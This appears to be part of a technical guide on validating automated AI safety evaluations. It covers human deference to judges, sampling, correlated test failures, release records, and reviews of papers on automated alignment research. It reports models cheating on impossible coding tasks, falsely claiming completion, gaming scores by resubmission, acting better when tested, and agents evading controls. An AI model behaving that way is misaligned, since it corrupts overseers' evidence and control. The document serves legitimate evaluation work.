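Shi and colleagues compared people's accuracy with and without a model's help, looking separately at the items the model got wrong. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people were right 36.7 percent of the time without this help and 20.6 percent with it. They did better with help on the items Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. On detailed plans for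 unsafe actions by agents, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 81.2 percent. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes.

When reviewers defer to a judge's verdicts, the judge looks more accurate than it is. In the example with 200 flags, suppose reviewers who can see the verdicts wrongly confirm 16 of the 80 false alarms and overlook one of the 3 failures in the unflagged sample. They would count 136 confirmed failures and estimate 65 missed ones, which raises the apparent sensitivity from 55 to 68 percent. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found this kind of distortion in subjective labelling tasks. Crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model scored significantly better against the resulting labels. Seeing the suggestions also made the crowdworkers more confident, but it did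 not make them faster.

Some people rely too little on AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and of the US Military Academy at West Point rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But they had answered before seeing the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

The effect also depends on what reviewers see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI-written sentences and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. These results are for the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

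| What reviewers saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The same, with reasons and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons and verdict helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, while showing evidence alone helped without any clear harm. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised reviewers, evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced overall accuracy. Results differ on how much harm the AI's wrong answers do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that model answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference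 when it was wrong.

Blind review is therefore the better way to measure a judge, but it has its own weakness with long transcripts. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who checked an agent's work from a detailed log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A team can combine the two kinds of review:

1. The reader sees the full transcript without the verdict and records a judgment that nobody can later overwrite.
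2. The reader then sees the passages the judge relied on, followed by its reasons and verdict, and may record a second judgment.
3. The team uses the first judgment to measure the judge's error rates and the second to decide what to fix.

Keeping both judgments also lets the team measure deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to count how often people drop a correct first answer for a wrong automated one. If that happens often, the second judgments need another check.

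### Dividing the reading time

Suppose the team in the example can read 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs and adds a second judge. The second judge flags 250 outputs, including 130 of the 200 that the first judge flagged. That leaves 190 disputed outputs, which only one judge flagged.

| Group | Outputs | People read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both judges flag it | 130 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
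| Only one judge flags it | 190 | 190 | 60 | 60 |
| Neither judge flags it | 9,680 | 680 at random | 4 | 57 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 164 | 217 |

With only the first judge, the team would have read the 200 outputs it flagged and a random 800 of the others, and would have found about 128 failures. With the second judge, reviewers find another 36, which is valuable if the team plans to fix them. The second judge improves the estimate of the failure rate less, because most of the uncertainty is about outputs that neither judge flagged. The 95 percent interval for the total number of failures is about 162 to 312 with one judge and 176 to 305 with two.

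To find faults to fix, the team should therefore start with the flagged and disputed outputs. To estimate a rate, it should instead divide its reading in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here that means reading about 840 outputs that neither judge flagged, 100 disputed ones and 60 that both flagged.

The team may have too many disputed outputs to read them all. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of language models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the items in a safety dataset. The same rate here would mean 1,000 to 2,000 disputes. If the team can't read them all, it should read a random sample and scale up the result. If it reads only the disputes that look most serious, it can't use them to estimate the rate.

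## Drawing a safety conclusion from many automated results

A developer usually bases a release decision on test results from many pipelines, which someone has to combine into a claim that the model is safe enough. That claim can be wrong even if every result is accurate.

Developers often combine results by judgement. Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by its overall impression, though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He is commenting on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. In one biology exercise, graders have never rated a report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below Anthropic's threshold for extra protection, but he wants to know what score would have crossed it. A developer that doesn't set that score before the test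 can explain away almost any result.

### Why ten passes can be worth little more than two

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each of ten tests has a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. But suppose the tests share a weakness that has a 2 percent chance of making them all miss the fault. The model might recognise every scenario as artificial, for example, or all ten tests might use a judge that misreads this fault. The chance that every test misses the fault is then at least 2 percent, however many tests the team adds.

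In general, the chance that all *n* tests miss the fault is

c + (1 − c) × q^n

where *c* is the chance that the shared cause defeats every test, and *q* is the chance that a single test misses the fault when the shared cause is absent. In the example *c* is 2 percent, and *q* has to be about 3.1 percent for each test's overall miss rate to stay at 5 percent. The table assumes that the model had a 10 percent chance of having the fault before testing and that the tests never raise false alarms.

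| Tests passed | All miss the fault: independent | All miss the fault: shared cause | Model has the fault: independent | Model has the fault: shared cause |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 2.0% | 1 in 90 trillion | 0.22% |

With a shared cause, the second test more than halves the remaining risk, and the other eight add almost nothing.

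A team can't discover a shared weakness by checking its tests one at a time, because each test misses 5 percent of faults whether or not the weakness is shared. It would have to run planted faults through all ten tests and count how many every test misses. If there are none among 150 planted faults, the true share could still be 2 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 planted faults with the same result. Even then, the shared weakness may affect natural faults but not planted ones.

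Comparing tests in pairs can also mislead. Suppose tests A, B and C each miss half of all faults. All three tests miss a quarter of the faults, only A misses another quarter, only B another and only C the rest. For any two tests, a quarter of the faults escape both, as would happen if the tests were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But a quarter of the faults also escape all three, twice the eighth expected from independent tests.

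### Misleading conclusions without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a plan where AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help gather evidence that the next is safe to deploy, partly through automated red-teaming. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this plan could lead people to deploy a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe, even if the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

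Their argument starts from what the research has to produce, a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, which they call an overall safety assessment. Calibration means that among models rated at 1 percent risk, about 1 percent should turn out to be scheming. That requirement is reasonable, but a developer could take a long time to discover that its estimates were wrong. If it put the risk at 1 percent for each of 20 models and the true risk was 10 percent, there would still be a 12 percent chance that none was scheming.

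The next premise is that such an assessment depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an honesty test shows about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red-teaming, which looks clear-cut, involves deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment and how to interpret a transcript.

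It is hard to dispute that such decisions exist, but there is less evidence that people get them systematically wrong. The paper's main example is the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves. This example shows that experts can be wrong together for a long time, but not how often reviewers misjudge AI safety research. Physicists also corrected the mistake through experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover a mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous model. This reply is stronger for future systems than for current ones, whose misbehaviour the paper describes as often easy to catch.

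Correlated uncertainty is the strongest part of the argument because it requires no assumptions about future AI. If an agent writes ten papers with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, an error in that theory can undermine all ten, even if each reported its own results accurately. Agents may also share weights and training data, reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods. Language models often make the same mistakes, as the tests of judge panels showed. The paper establishes that an assessment could be badly overconfident, but not by how much, because it doesn't estimate how large these shared causes are.

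The last premise is that reviewers will find AI agents' mistakes harder to spot than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the target model that it is being tested.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review.
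- Future research may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

The evidence from current models shows that errors are common, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find. The paper cites results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. The researchers agree that reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Unfamiliarity could even help reviewers if it makes mistakes stand out, as that file name would to anyone who looked.

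Suppose a body of research contains 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. Training on reviewers' approval then discourages the errors they catch, so the obvious errors fall by 90 percent and the subtle ones by 10 percent, leaving 9 of each. Reviewers catch about 9 of these 18 and miss the other 9.

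The research has improved, since half as many errors get through. But a team that still thought its reviewers caught 82 percent of errors would conclude that they had missed only about 2. After training on approval, a detection rate measured on human work, or on an earlier model's work, may therefore be far too optimistic. The paper suggests that AI research could contain more hidden errors than human research, but training on approval doesn't by itself mean that it will. If the agents produced ten times as much research, though, 90 errors would get through instead of 9.

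### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for these tasks. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a poor measure, and nobody can check directly whether its new tests are any better.

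Scalable oversight uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Many versions split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue until a person has to settle only one crucial point. But some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge, and existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

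The paper proposes experiments on both approaches but doesn't report any. Several would use problems whose answers researchers already know, such as projects completed after a model's training data ends. In another, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with an agent's help. This applies the idea of planting faults in models to the arguments about them, so it could measure how often a review process accepts a false conclusion.

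Researchers could also map the shared assumptions behind a conclusion with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. This accounts well for known connections, but people have to supply them, so the diagram would omit any common cause they don't know about.

### Automated researchers on measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results on a narrower task. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and social bias. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a proposed method before seeing any results, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate program for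 scoring. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of improvement = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. A method that achieved 40 percent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it about 27 percent. This keeps good results on some tests from hiding a lack of progress on another.

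For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every comparison using Petri audits. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests that varied tests help.

These checks still have a lot in common. Chen and colleagues chose unseen benchmarks that test the same cause of failure as the visible ones, and for power seeking they used different games from the same collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the Petri audits. The checks are good evidence that the methods didn't simply memorise the benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the methods would prevent other kinds of deception or power seeking.

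The tests of general ability show how a series of passes can hide a problem. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten reported methods passed, yet the instruction-following score fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. With only 200 prompts, the check let through any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If the methods had no real effect, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because all ten tests used the same prompts and some used the same original model. Still, the results together suggest a real loss that each check was too weak to detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged.

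For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their failures and people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

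An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. However, the monitor may have missed other cheating. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the methods, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the agents and their reviewers may have had the same blind spots.

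In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

### Where the two papers disagree

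The papers mostly concern different tasks. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents can improve scores that people chose, while Bowkis and colleagues ask whether anyone can conclude from such scores that a powerful new model is safe. Agents could be very good at improving the scores even if the scores didn't support that conclusion.

Researchers disagree about how much human judgement a benchmark removes. Chen and colleagues argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance. Bowkis and colleagues regard the step from a benchmark to a conclusion about alignment as one of the hardest judgements. The experiment's design supports Bowkis and colleagues. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 replies to check that it measured the intended behaviour. People still had to make the difficult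 judgement, which they did before the agents started work.

Chen and colleagues accept much of the other paper's argument. They warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that public benchmarks and automated audits only approximate how a model behaves in use. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A team could therefore reasonably use automated researchers to reduce a failure it measures well, but it shouldn't treat success there as evidence about failures it has no test for.

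### What system cards and official guidance cover

To judge how far published results depend on one another, a reader needs to know which judges and environments they share, how people checked them and what changed since the last model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its alignment results by behaviour, such as obeying restrictions and avoiding deception. It also has sections on simulated deployment and on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The outside tests are especially useful if they don't share OpenAI's judges and environments. But no heading in the card's first nine chapters is about judge validation, human review or changes of method, so a reader has to look for these details test by test.

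OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence and the limits of each: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Combining them makes sense because they draw on different cases. For example, a model that recognises a fixed test may still show problems in ordinary use. But if the same judge grades all three, its blind spots will affect all of them.

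Official guidance covers running automated tests more fully than combining their results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It advises evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as the target model's, along with the exact version of the model, code and settings. It also advises them to record each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and to keep the items they use to adjust a test separate from those they use for the final score. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. Its guidance doesn't cover tests of how models tend to behave or how to interpret results.

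In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST presents the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and notes that such tests can't serve every purpose. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, applies statistical models to data from 22 language models to measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. This method helps with random error but doesn't correct errors made by a faulty judge.

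A broader draft, which NIST (2026) opened for comment in August, comes closer to addressing how to combine evidence. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft's process starts with an organisation's objectives and ends with a stage called "synthesize and interrogate". The aim is to check whether an evaluation answered the question the organisation needed answered, since a passing score alone can create false confidence.

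In October, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to red-team their monitoring systems with both people and AI, and to have independent auditors assess those systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the document defines a "near-miss" as an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses can reveal a shared weakness in a pipeline before it spoils a whole set of results.

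### What a release decision should record

A release decision should record enough for someone else to reconstruct the argument and see which parts of it depend on the same assumptions:

- the exact claim, including the model version, safeguards and uses that it covers, and the estimated chance of a serious fault that every test missed
- the results of all planned tests, including those that the team abandoned or repeated
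- the attacker, judge, test items, harness and contractor behind each result
- the judge's error rates on this model, the number of human labels behind them, and how many flagged and unflagged transcripts people read
- every change of method, the reason for it, and whether the team made it before or after seeing the results
- the failures that nobody tested for, the people who made the decision, and the findings that would reverse it

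The list of components shows how many results would still be usable if one component failed. For example, if nine of ten results came from the same harness and someone finds that its simulated mail server was down, the team has one usable result left.

When the evaluation method changes, the old and new methods need to be run on the same model. Suppose the old model has a failure rate of 6 percent under the old method, and the new model has a rate of 4 percent under the new one. If the old model's rate under the new method is 3 percent, the new model is probably worse despite the drop from 6 to 4 percent, provided the judge is equally accurate on both models.

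### When to stop relying on a pipeline

The team should decide before testing which findings will count against the pipeline and which will block the release. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will flag it. Rerunning a failed test until it passes would clear many of these false flags, but it would also miss more real faults. If a test randomly misses a real fault in 5 percent of runs, accepting any pass in three runs raises the miss rate to 14 percent. A flag should therefore stand until someone has read the transcript and found a specific reason to dismiss it.

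A serious failure that people have confirmed should block the release until the developer has dealt with it, because no number of passes elsewhere can cancel it. Other findings cast doubt on the pipeline itself:

| Finding | What the team should stop relying on |
|---|---|
| People find many more missed failures than the judge's recorded sensitivity implies | Every rate from that judge, until people have labelled a new sample |
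| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | Passes on any scenario that it could recognise |
| The harness had a broken tool or an open network connection | Every run in that environment, unless the logs show that the fault had no effect |
| The conclusion changes with a reasonable choice of judge, cutoff or treatment of broken runs | The conclusion, until the team can justify one choice on other grounds |
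| The judge's scores improve during training but blind human ratings don't | That judge's scores as evidence of improvement |
| A user or outside tester finds a serious failure that the pipeline should have caught | Passes for that kind of failure, and any other result that depends on the part of the pipeline that missed it |
| The transcripts or judge logs are missing | Any result that nobody can now check |

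The October practices advise operators to confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, and to resume only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The same approach suits a pipeline that has missed a failure. Before using it again, the team should test the repaired version on new examples of that failure as well as the original, since a repair can easily fix only the original.
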